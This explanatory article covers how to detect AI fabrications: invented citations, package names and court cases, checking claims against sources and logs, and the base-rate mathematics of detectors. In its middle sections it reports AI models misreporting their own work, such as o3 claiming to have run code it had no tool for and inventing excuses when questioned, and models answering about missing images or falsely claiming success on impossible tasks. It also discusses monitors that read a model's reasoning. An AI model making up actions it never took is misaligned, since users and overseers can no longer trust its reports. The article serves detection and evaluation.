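Peer review is a poor substitute for looking up each reference. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz said that an AI app had inserted a fake reference into one of his papers while he was using it to polish the text. The reference got past several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it.

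Automated checks at submission would take little effort by comparison. GPTZero, another company that sells such tools, screened more than 700,000 references in papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference. The program could not make the final decision, but it left people only 9,000 references to check, about 1.3% of the total.

### Do the newest models still invent references?

In November 2026, *Nature* reported that new models almost never invent references. The report was based on an analysis by Queen and Zou (2026) in the blog post *The shelf life of LLM findings*. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* notes that the post had not been peer reviewed. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, thinks months of review would probably have made the results stale.

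Queen and Zou retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One came from Walters and Wilder, who asked ChatGPT in 2023 to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, but some models still invent them.

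The post classifies this finding as "expired", which is a weaker claim than "almost never". A finding counts as expired when a trend fitted across models puts the effect at a fifth of its original size or less. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so the finding could be classified as expired even if about one reference in nine were still invented.

The audits show invented references still rising, but this doesn't contradict the retest, because the audits cover earlier papers. The PNAS study ends in March 2026, and Zhao and colleagues measured rates only up to August 2025. Medical papers also typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, according to The Decoder, so hardly any of the audited authors could have used the newest models in the retest.

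According to UA.News, Topaz gives another reason, which is that many people still use older models. Models differ enough for this to matter. In the tests by Topaz and colleagues, 26 models without web search had to supply the missing reference in 69 biomedical passages. Ministral 3B, a small model, fabricated 98.4% of its answers, compared with 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. But none of the audits recorded which models the authors had used, so this explanation has not been tested.

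It also can't be the whole explanation, because 35.3% is much higher than "almost never". All five of those models were released in May 2026 or earlier, so some of the difference may be recent progress. The tasks also differed. A model writing a literature review can choose which works to mention and stick to famous ones. In the biomedical test, it had to find a source for a particular passage, and 50 of the 69 passages had already been published with an invented reference. A suitable paper may not have existed for every passage.

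The harder task is probably closer to how invented references get into papers. Topaz told CBS News that they arise when an author states something as fact and then asks an AI tool for a citation. Naboulsi tested open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters and found that asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but not, on the whole, in base models. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. The increase was larger than when the prompt only asked for a longer answer.

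Some models avoid inventing references by declining requests. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in the biomedical test, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests. It fabricated 21.3% of the references it did supply. Declining is the right response when a model can't identify a source, but a low fabrication rate is less informative without knowing how often the model answered.

Wider use of language models could also increase the number of fake references even as the models improve. If models supply 10% of all references and invent 20% of those, 2% of all references are fake. If they later supply 60% and invent 5% of those, the share rises to 3%. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of writing with a language model, though that includes help with wording as well as with references. The Decoder also mentions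 *paper mills* (businesses that sell fake papers) and changes in how databases index articles as possible causes.

Publication delay is the best-established of these explanations. An audit of papers submitted from late 2026 onwards would show whether the improvement reaches the published literature.

### Software packages

Programmers often install *packages*, ready-made pieces of code, by name from a public registry such as PyPI, the main one for the Python programming language. A model that generates code may also generate instructions to install a package that does not exist but whose name sounds like an obvious choice for the task.

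Looking up a package name is simpler than looking up a reference, because the name is either in the registry or not. The match must be exact, since a name that differs by one letter belongs to a different package, and criminals sometimes register misspelled names hoping someone will install their code by mistake.

If a model often recommends the same nonexistent package, an attacker can register that name and fill the package with malicious code. A check that the name exists will then pass, and the package will install. A careful check therefore also covers when the package first appeared, who maintains it and how many people use it. A package registered last week is suspicious if the model describes it as a standard tool. The safest method is to let the model install only packages that the developer has already approved.

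Queen and Zou list invented package names among the findings that have "weakened" rather than expired, meaning by their definition that more than a fifth of the original effect remained in September 2026. Invented package names therefore seem to be fading more slowly than invented references.

### Court cases

A lawyer can look up a judgment by its position in a published series. "*Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954)" means that the judgment begins on page 483 of volume 347 of the United States Reports. If a model attaches those numbers to another case, the lookup will return *Brown* and the case names won't match. If it invents a page number that falls in the middle of a judgment, no case will begin there.

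Naboulsi used CourtListener, a free database of American court records, to check that the invented cases in some test questions did not match real ones. As with journals, a missing entry does not prove that a case is invented, because some rulings never appear in a published series and no single database holds them all. A lawyer may have to ask the court that supposedly issued the judgment.

These errors still reach the courts. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 *New York Times* report in which a leading law firm said AI "hallucinations" had caused errors in a court filing. They expect such errors to be more common in legal filings than in science, where indexes and editors offer more protection. That is a reasonable guess, but their data come only from scholarly papers.

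Connecting a model to a case database helps but doesn't solve the problem. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools with such access. These rates don't measure only nonexistent cases. They also include wrong statements about the law, such as getting a real ruling backwards, and real cases that don't support the point.

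### Checking what a real source says

A reference can pass every lookup and still not support the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues consider this more common than invented references and harder to detect. Their audit did not look for it. Topaz and colleagues checked whether papers existed, but not whether they supported the passages that cited them.

To find such errors, a checker has to compare what the answer claims with what the source says. It first splits the answer into separate claims, since one sentence can be partly right. For example, the sentence "sotorasib, approved in the United States in 2021, targets KRAS G12D and has few side effects" contains separate claims about the drug's approval, target and side effects. The checker then retrieves a passage for each claim, from the cited source or a web search, and a model or a person decides whether the passage supports it.

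| Claim | What a source would show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The United States approved sotorasib in 2021 | Approval in May 2021 | Supported |
| Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D | The target is KRAS G12C | Contradicted |
| Sotorasib has few side effects | A list of side effects, but no standard for "few" | Unclear |

Each claim has to make sense on its own. If the program extracts only "it targets KRAS G12D", the search may return a different drug that does have that target, and the checker will approve a false statement.

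The labelling system that Obeso and colleagues built in 2025 found 81% of planted errors but also rejected 16% of unchanged details. At those rates, it would raise about three false alarms and one or two correct ones on an answer with 18 true details and 2 false ones. Newer models may well do better.

When a search fails, a real reference can look invented. Naboulsi used a language model with web search to judge whether references existed, and its searches became less reliable during the experiment. The model then failed to confirm some real works, which made fabrication look more common than it was. A checker should therefore report "no evidence found" separately from "contradicted", and its developer should regularly test it on claims known to be true.

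The source can also be wrong. Mo and colleagues wrote altered trial reports in which a toaster replaces a drug. If a model summarises these reports, a checker that compares the summary with them will find support for every claim.

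## How can false claims about the assistant's own work be caught?

A chatbot that summarises a report implies that it has read the report. If the upload failed and the model worked from the file name alone, every sentence of the summary could still be true, and checking it against other sources would not expose the false implication that the model had read the report. Anyone who knows the system can reject an assistant's claim to have done something it could never do. When the assistant claims something it could have done, such as opening a file or running a test, only a record of its actions can show whether it did.

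### Claims that could never be true

An assistant on a website has no kitchen, so "I baked this at home last weekend" is false no matter what happened in the conversation. For *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) took about 900 short exchanges from nine sources and asked people whether a machine could truthfully say such things. In some collections that developers commonly used to train dialogue systems, people judged 20% to 30% of the utterances impossible for a machine. Their judgments differed little whether they imagined a digital assistant or a humanoid robot. The original speakers were mostly people talking about their own lives, so a model that imitates them will sometimes claim experiences it can't have had, such as eating lunch.

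Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a more elaborate case. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. On the night of 31 March, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional home of the Simpsons, to sign a contract. On 1 April, it told customers that it would deliver products "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode, and one incident with an old model is weak evidence of how common such claims are.

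The claim "I ran the code" has to be false if the model has no tool for running code, but many assistants now have one. A detector therefore needs a list of the tools available in that conversation. Without it, a model acting as judge has to rely on descriptions of chatbots in its training text, and it might reject a true claim because older assistants couldn't search the web or send email.

### Invented actions in a pre-release o3

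Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and found that it made many false claims about running code. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) describes the tests, in which o3 had no tool for running code. The researchers first noticed these claims in their own conversations with the model. They then built an agent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to try to draw out more examples by talking to o3, and analysed the transcripts with automatic classifiers and Docent, their own transcript-analysis program.

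A user asked o3 for a random prime number. When the user questioned its answer, o3 claimed to have tested the number with a Python program and gave the program's supposed output. The number was divisible by 3. o3 blamed a typing mistake, and later claimed that it had generated a real prime but lost it through a clipboard glitch. Elsewhere, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro and copied the results into the chat.

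Anyone can reject the claim about the laptop, but only someone who knew that the assistant had no coding tool could reject the claim about the Python program. The number was easier to check, because adding up its digits shows whether it is divisible by 3.

The researchers and their agent were looking for false claims, so the transcripts don't show how often o3 made them in ordinary use. In those transcripts, further questions produced more invented detail, so asking a model to explain itself can be a poor check. Transluce also found that false claims of having used a code tool were more common from OpenAI's reasoning models than from its GPT models.

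Transluce suggested several explanations. Training that rewards only correct final answers does little to encourage a model to say that it can't do something, much like benchmarks that reward guessing. Writing as if it had run code may also help a model with some training problems, because writing out a program and its expected output is a way to work through a calculation. The system also discarded o3's hidden reasoning after each turn, so when a user asked how o3 had found a number, the model had no record of that reasoning and could only give a plausible account.

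The missing reasoning explanation fits the prime number conversation particularly well, but it doesn't explain why a model would invent an action in its first reply. Some inventions also don't look like attempts to earn a reward. For example, a model gains nothing by claiming to have spent a weekend on documents it processed in under a minute, since most users would prefer the faster answer. It may be filling in what a person given the same task would say. Transluce offered its explanations as hypotheses, and its transcripts aren't enough to determine which are correct.

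### Questions about images that aren't there

In a simpler test, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. The right response is to point out that the image is missing. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the training behind this improvement. OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks needed a network connection or hardware that the model didn't have. In other tasks, the web browser returned only errors, or the user's request lacked something essential. The missing-image test closely resembles the tasks with incomplete requests, so part of the gain may come from practice on similar problems. In a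 separate coding test, GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 on 10 of 11 types of obstacle.

The improvement was uneven in later models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was more willing than its predecessors to make up answers about missing images. The table combines results from both system cards. OpenAI calls all these figures deception rates and defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took.

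| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict answer format | 87% (formats not separated) | 9% (formats not separated) | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient answer format | As above | As above | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browser that returns errors | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding test | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

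A prompt with a strict format might end with "Only output an integer", which leaves the model no permitted way to report that the image is missing. OpenAI thinks this partly explains GPT-5.2's high rate. It can't be the full explanation, because GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 with the lenient format, and the format made almost no difference to GPT-5.1. Developers who need a number can define a special value for missing input. Yang and Wang's "flawed" option had a similar purpose and nearly eliminated missed flaws in engineering problems.

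The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 may be smaller than it looks, because the first card counted responses that a classifier labeled deceptive, while the update describes measuring whether the model attempted an answer. The coding results are also hard to interpret. When a task didn't match the code provided, GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole codebase from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign because the model tried to do the work and didn't falsely claim success.

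By 2026, OpenAI had added a test closer to ordinary use. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI took real conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply, and labelled the replies automatically. OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to cause very significant increases in misaligned behaviour. The test checks for large changes. It doesn't measure invented actions alone, because its categories of deception also include asking for unnecessary confirmations.

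Yang and Wang found, using impossible engineering problems, that newer models still falsely report success. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay credited to Claude and published by Hetzscholdt, mentions an external test in which GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. That figure is second-hand and comes from a different test, so it can't be added to the table.

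### Matching each claim to the log

The software that passes a request to the model can catch descriptions of missing images by counting how many images the user attached. If there are none, any description of what a chart shows has no basis, however sensible it sounds, so the software doesn't need to judge the answer.

Other claims take more work to check. A checker first extracts each action the assistant claims to have taken, along with the file or tool involved and the reported result. It then looks for a matching entry in the *log*, the surrounding software's record of tool calls and received files. If it finds one, it compares the reported result with the recorded output.

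For example, a user uploads a 40-page report and some code. The assistant replies that it has read the whole report, run all 12 tests successfully and compared the figures with those on the agency's website.

| Claim | Log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole report | Pages 1 to 10 reached the model | Contradicted |
| Ran all 12 tests | One run of 12 tests | Supported |
| All 12 passed | 11 passed, 1 failed | Contradicted |
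| Compared the figures with the website | No web search or page request | No matching action |

The first row depends on recording what the model received, not just what the user uploaded. Hetzscholdt lists several ways these can differ. A scanned PDF may contain no readable text, a long file may exceed the model's limit, and a link may lead to a login page. The model may then get an empty or shortened document with no error message. A log with only the file name and "upload complete" would wrongly support the claim.

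The order of events also matters. If the assistant runs the tests, changes the code and then announces that the tests pass, the log contains a successful run only of the old version, so the checker has to find a run after the last change. The checker should also read the outcome of each call, because the log includes calls that failed. If a page never loaded, the assistant can truthfully claim to have tried to open it, but can't use that attempt as evidence of what was on the page.

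Extracting the claims is probably the least reliable step. "I ran the tests" is easy to recognise, but "the report recommends closing two branches" also implies that the assistant has read the relevant part. A checker that searches only for explicit claims, with verbs such as "read" or "opened", would miss it. A safer rule is to treat every statement about a supplied document as a claim to have received that document.

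OpenAI's figures don't measure the accuracy of log matching, because its main monitor reads the model's reasoning. The closest comparison is Obeso and colleagues' labelling system, which searched the web for each detail and missed about a fifth of the planted errors. Matching against a log should be easier than searching the web, because the relevant entries are in one place and many results, such as a count of failed tests, can be compared exactly. But a developer would have to measure this, for instance by planting false claims in genuine final messages and counting how many the checker finds and how many true claims it rejects.

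### What a log cannot show

A log can show that a document reached the model, but not that the model used it. An assistant might receive a 40-page document and still write a summary from general knowledge. Asking the assistant for quotations helps, because a program can search the document for the exact words. Users who can't see the log can do this too. However, a genuine quotation from page 3 doesn't show that the assistant used page 30.

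A log records what a tool returned, which may differ from what happened in the world. In Project Vend, an experiment run by Anthropic and Andon Labs, the email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the model. A log of a successful email would have supported the claim "I have contacted the wholesaler", although no outside supplier had received anything. The assistant had called the email tool and reported this honestly, so a checker that looked only for invented actions would have been right to pass the claim.

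Notes that a model writes for itself can't serve as independent evidence of what it did. Later on 1 April, the shop assistant's notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team in which someone supposedly told the assistant that it had been modified to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic reports that no such meeting took place. A checker that relied on those notes would have wrongly confirmed the meeting. A coding agent's progress file has the same problem unless another program writes it.

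The lack of a log entry for a claimed action is evidence against the claim only if the log is complete. The assistant may have handed part of the task to another agent, or used a program on the user's computer that keeps its own records. The checker then needs to look at those records too. Completeness matters even more for claims such as "I didn't change any other files", because no single entry can support them.

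A tool call can also be genuine but uninformative. If a model writes a test that passes whatever the code does, the log will correctly show a pass, and someone has to read the test to find the problem. Other claims, such as "I considered three alternatives" or "I double-checked the arithmetic", don't involve a tool. They may describe steps in the model's written reasoning or steps that never happened.

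### Reading the reasoning or asking for a confession

OpenAI's monitor looks for such cases in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. For example, it can flag an answer that describes a page when the reasoning mentions that the page didn't load. On an internal collection of deceptive and honest conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%. These figures cover several types of deception, including overconfidence and invented facts, so accuracy on invented actions alone could differ. The production rates in the table are the shares of responses that monitors of this type flagged, not confirmed counts of false claims.

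In tests that OpenAI added to the card in April 2026, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. The tests covered many kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't show that reasoning is better than a log for checking whether an assistant opened a file, and a log is still more direct evidence of that. Reasoning is more useful for claims that leave no trace in a log, if the model writes it out honestly. OpenAI therefore also measures whether models can control what their reasoning looks like. GPT-5.4 followed instructions to do so in only 0.3% of cases when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long, which suggests that it would have trouble hiding anything there on purpose. Outsiders usually can't check claims against the full reasoning because they don't have access to it.

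Another approach is to train the model to report its own violations. OpenAI did this with a version of GPT-5.

 

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that the model either avoided hallucinating or admitted it 81.4% of the time across five hallucination tests.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

The four figures add up to 95.3%, so a few cases are unaccounted for. Going by these figures, the model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed in about 21% of the cases where it hadn't hallucinated, and roughly one in five of its confessions was false. The tests covered hallucinations in general, so they don't show how often the model would admit to inventing a test run.

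Even so, the result is much better than in the prime number conversation, where o3 stood by its account when questioned. The training may explain the difference, but the timing of the question could matter too. A model can't admit an error it can't detect, and without its earlier reasoning it may have no record of whether it ran the program. An assistant that received an empty file without an error message has the same difficulty, so the log of received files is better evidence than the assistant's answer in that case.

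## How often is a flag right, and what should follow from it?

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are fabricated. A detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other answers, so it raises 40 correct flags and 95 false ones. Only 30% of its flags are right. If 400 of the 1,000 answers are fabricated, the same detector raises 320 correct flags and 60 false ones, and 84% of its flags are right.

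Only the *base rate* differs between the two cases, meaning the share of bad answers among all the answers that the detector sees. If $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the share of bad answers that the detector catches and $f$ the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

The base rate also determines how many bad answers remain among the unflagged ones.

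| Fabricated answers per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right | Fabricated answers among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 2 of 893 (0.2%) |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 of 865 (1.2%) |
| 150 | 120 | 85 | 59% | 30 of 795 (3.8%) |
| 400 | 320 | 60 | 84% | 80 of 620 (12.9%) |

Most flags are wrong when fabrications are rare, although an unflagged answer is then very likely to be sound. When fabrications are common, most flags are right, but about one in eight unflagged answers is fabricated.

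This is easier to work out with odds. A flag from this detector multiplies the odds that an answer is fabricated by $r/f$, which is 8. At a base rate of 5%, a flag raises the odds from 1:19 to 8:19, a probability of about 30%. The absence of a flag multiplies the odds by $(1-r)/(1-f)$, or about 0.22. The LoRA probe of Obeso and colleagues, which caught 72% of hallucinated details at a false-alarm rate of 10%, is nearly as good as the detector in this example.

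The calculation assumes that the detector works equally well at every base rate, which is probably too generous. As a model improves, the remaining errors may be the hardest to detect. When Kim and colleagues invited models to say "I don't know", detectors missed an average of half of the persistent errors that remained. If the example detector caught only half of the 50 fabrications, 21% of its flags would be right.

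### Error rates in 2026

Two tests of chatbots on questions about the US midterm elections produced error rates almost exactly matching the two base rates in the example. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study of seven chatbots for Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit that studies democracy. In October, 5.1% of the answers contained at least one clear factual error. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* reports that the startup Forum AI tested eight chatbots and found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of their answers.

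The two tests used different questions and probably different standards. For example, IFPG's figure rises to 10.9% if it includes misleading claims. The grading may also matter, since Forum AI used its own AI model to grade answers in an earlier test of four chatbots, which found errors in nearly 36% of election answers, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. An automatic grader is itself a detector with false alarms. If the example detector graded 1,000 answers of which 50 were bad, it would report an error rate of 13.5%. False alarms alone would not turn 5% into 40%, but they are a good reason not to treat either figure as the true rate.

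Error rates also varied within the IFPG study. On questions about how to vote, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one in three of these questions, and ChatGPT on one in ten. At those rates, the example detector's flags would be right 80% of the time for Claude and 47% for ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that IFPG had run some of its tests through the programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared the interface with the website and found similar results.

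Base rates vary by subject. *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a test of 33 models by University College London and UNESCO. The leading models usually got about 90% of the climate questions right, but only 78% of those about how confident the UN's climate panel is in its findings. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots, when asked about ten false claims spreading online, repeated them more than 28% of the time.

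The last column of the table applies the example detector to these rates. Nobody has run it on the actual answers.

| Test | Bad answers | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Election questions, clear factual errors (IFPG) | 5.1% | 30% |
| Questions about how to vote (IFPG) | 13.9% | 56% |
| Confidence in climate findings, leading models | About 22% | 69% |
| False claims in the news (NewsGuard) | Over 28% | Over 75% |
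| Election questions, any factual error (Forum AI) | Nearly 40% | 84% |

Accuracy also depends on the form of the question. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories. The best systems got over 90% right on multiple-choice questions, but their accuracy fell by 11% to 13% when they had to answer in their own words. For a system that starts at 90% accuracy, the error rate roughly doubles, from 10% to between 20% and 23%.

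False reports by an assistant about its own work appear to be much rarer. OpenAI's monitor flagged 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses in real ChatGPT traffic as deceptive. If that were the base rate, only 12% of the example detector's flags would be right.

### Counting the questions a model declines

Detectors usually check the answers a model gives, so a model that abstains can have a low error rate per question and a high one per answer. GPT-5-mini, for example, abstained on about 63% of the SimpleQA questions and got 57% of the rest wrong. o4-mini abstained on less than 3% and got 79% of the rest wrong. SimpleQA is deliberately difficult, so neither error rate is a good estimate for everyday questions.

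Abstention still varies greatly by model and task. Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests for biomedical references in tests by Topaz and colleagues. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested models on more than 22,000 artificial questions about government services, such as how to apply for a benefit. The models rarely admitted that they didn't know something and tried to answer every question, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. They included Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and ChatGPT-4o, which are smaller or older than current flagship models and may abstain less.

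### The same 22 questions every day

A single test also can't show how much answers change from day to day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. As Full Fact describes in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff assessed the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, the test began in mid-July 2026 and covered Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

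Full Fact calls the results mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But the models sometimes presented old information as current, and several gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

TRT Haber gives several examples, and a different check would be needed for each.

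| Error | What could catch it |
|---|---|
| Several models dated England's last major football trophy to 2025 on some days (correct) and to 2022 on others | Asking again |
| On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July | A current source |
| Several chatbots gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025 | A current source |
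| Gemini reported 12,210 small-boat arrivals for the first half of 2026 | Comparing the dates behind the figures |

Gemini had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from 14,526, the total up to and including 1 August. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes arrivals on 1 August. The answer would pass an arithmetic check, and the number doesn't look odd.

If each chatbot answered every question once a day, the test produced about 7,700 answers, which is a lot of evidence about how steady the answers are. But 22 hand-picked questions are too few to estimate a general base rate, and the choice of questions matters a great deal. In a separate experiment, Full Fact asked several chatbots about claims it was about to fact-check, and some identified AI-generated political banners as real. A detector for breaking news would need to catch a different mix of errors from one for questions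 about voter ID.

### Why published scores can mislead

Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on the base rate, so a precision figure is hard to carry over to another setting. In the SelfCheckGPT experiment, 73% of the sentences contained errors. On a set like that, 96% of the example detector's flags would be right, compared with 30% when only 5% of the answers are bad. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so you can't tell from it what share of flags would be right in use.

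Researchers also need to label which test answers are wrong, and mistakes in these labels affect every detector's score. Many studies label answers automatically with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. They count an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3.

If the reference answer to "What is the capital of France?" is "Paris", the correct reply "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29 because just one of its six words matches, and the method labels it a hallucination. If the reference were that full sentence, the wrong answer "The capital of France is Lyon" would score 0.83 and count as correct.

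*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested two ways of flagging wrong answers, ROUGE-L and a language model (GPT-4o-mini) acting as judge, against three people's verdicts on 200 answers by Mistral 7B. Both methods found 96% of the wrong answers. But when ROUGE-L labelled an answer wrong, people agreed only 40% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both probably do better on ordinary samples.

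They then scored six detectors against both sets of labels, using three collections of questions. The table gives the average AUROC for four of the detectors. Eigenscore and eRank both use the model's hidden states.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L labels | Llama 3.1 8B, judge's labels | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral 7B, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
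| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

On Llama, Eigenscore and eRank look slightly better than semantic entropy with ROUGE-L labels but are clearly worse with the judge's labels. The paper's headline figure, a drop of 45.9%, comes from perplexity on one set of questions, where its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage divides the drop by the lower value. Measured from the original value, the drop is 31%. But on Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy did slightly better with the judge's labels.

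Answer length explains part of the problem. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L whether or not they were correct, so a detector that mainly responds to length scores well at finding "hallucinations". Eigenscore correlated with length at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no new claims, raised the measured AUROC on one set of questions from 0.852 to 0.964.

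Answers the judge marked wrong also tended to be longer, perhaps because a model elaborates on its first mistake, so length is a useful baseline. The average length of several answers to a question, with no other information, reached a mean AUROC of 0.721 on Llama and 0.713 on Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy was better on average for both models, though its lead on Mistral was so small that it may not justify the extra work of comparing meanings. *The Illusion of Progress* describes length as rivalling or exceeding semantic entropy, which is true only of some individual question sets.

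These results come from two small models and short factual questions, and GPT-4o-mini made some mistakes. The judge also counted refusals as hallucinations, so a detector could raise its score by flagging "I don't know". Still, Hussain and Kantarcioglu also found that flawed test data had inflated detectors' scores. To learn how often flags will be right, a developer should test the detector on answers from the system it will be used on, have people label a random sample of them, and check whether the detector does better than answer length alone.

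### Combining scores with a fixed false-alarm rate

A detector may work well on one model and badly on another, which is a reason to use several. But flagging an answer whenever any one of them flags it can increase false alarms. Three detectors that each wrongly flag 10% of sound answers could together flag up to 30% of them.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, combine several scores while keeping the overall false-alarm rate below a chosen limit. Their method needs a *calibration set*, a collection of questions that the model is known to answer correctly. For each score, it asks how unusual the new value would be among those questions:

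$$q = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration questions that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{size of the calibration set}}$$

With 999 calibration questions, of which 11 score at least as high as the new one, $q$ is 12/1,000, or 0.012. The method sorts the values of $q$ for all $K$ scores from smallest to largest. It raises a flag if, at any position $j$ in that order, the value satisfies

$$q_{(j)} \leq \frac{\alpha}{(1+\epsilon)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}\right)} \cdot \frac{j}{K}$$

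Here $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin for chance variation in the calibration set. The table uses three scores, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 1$.

| Position | Value of $q$ | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.0091 | No |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.0182 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.0273 | No |

Two fairly unusual values together are enough to raise a flag, but the smallest value alone is not. With these settings and 999 calibration questions, the theorem guarantees with at least 90% probability that the false-alarm rate is at most 10%. The required size of the calibration set doesn't depend on the model or subject.

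The guarantee requires new questions with sound answers to resemble the calibration questions. It limits only the false-alarm rate, not the share of errors the method misses or the share of flags that are wrong. The detector in the opening example has a false-alarm rate of exactly 10%, but most of its flags are wrong when the base rate of errors is 5%.

Li and colleagues tested the method on four model families and two question sets. They report consistently good results from combining the scores, whereas the individual scores varied a lot between models and question sets. But all the scores they combined measure disagreement or uncertainty among repeated answers, so combining them can't be expected to reveal an error that the model makes every time.

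They also used ROUGE-L to build the calibration set, accepting a question only if at least 18 of 20 answers scored high enough. ROUGE-L tends to reject long correct answers, so the set may contain too few of them. The false-alarm rate on such answers could then exceed the limit, even though the mathematics is right. Better labels would fix this without changing the method.

### Removing claims until the rest are reliable

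*Conformal filtering* limits a different error, which is leaving a false claim in the answer. It splits the answer into separate claims, scores how well supported each one is, and deletes those that do not score above a threshold. The aim is that, for a chosen error level $\alpha$, everything left is correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

The threshold comes from calibration questions whose claims someone has already marked as true or false. Suppose an answer about the drug sotorasib contains three claims with these scores:

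| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The United States approved it in 2021 | 0.95 | Yes |
| It targets KRAS G12D | 0.70 | No |
| Patients take it as a tablet | 0.55 | Yes |

The filter's threshold must be at least 0.70 to remove the false claim, and this also removes the true claim about the tablet. For each calibration question, the method finds the lowest threshold that removes the false claims, then sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest. With $n$ questions and an error level of $\alpha$, it uses the threshold at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. For 99 questions and an error level of 10%, that is the 90th lowest.

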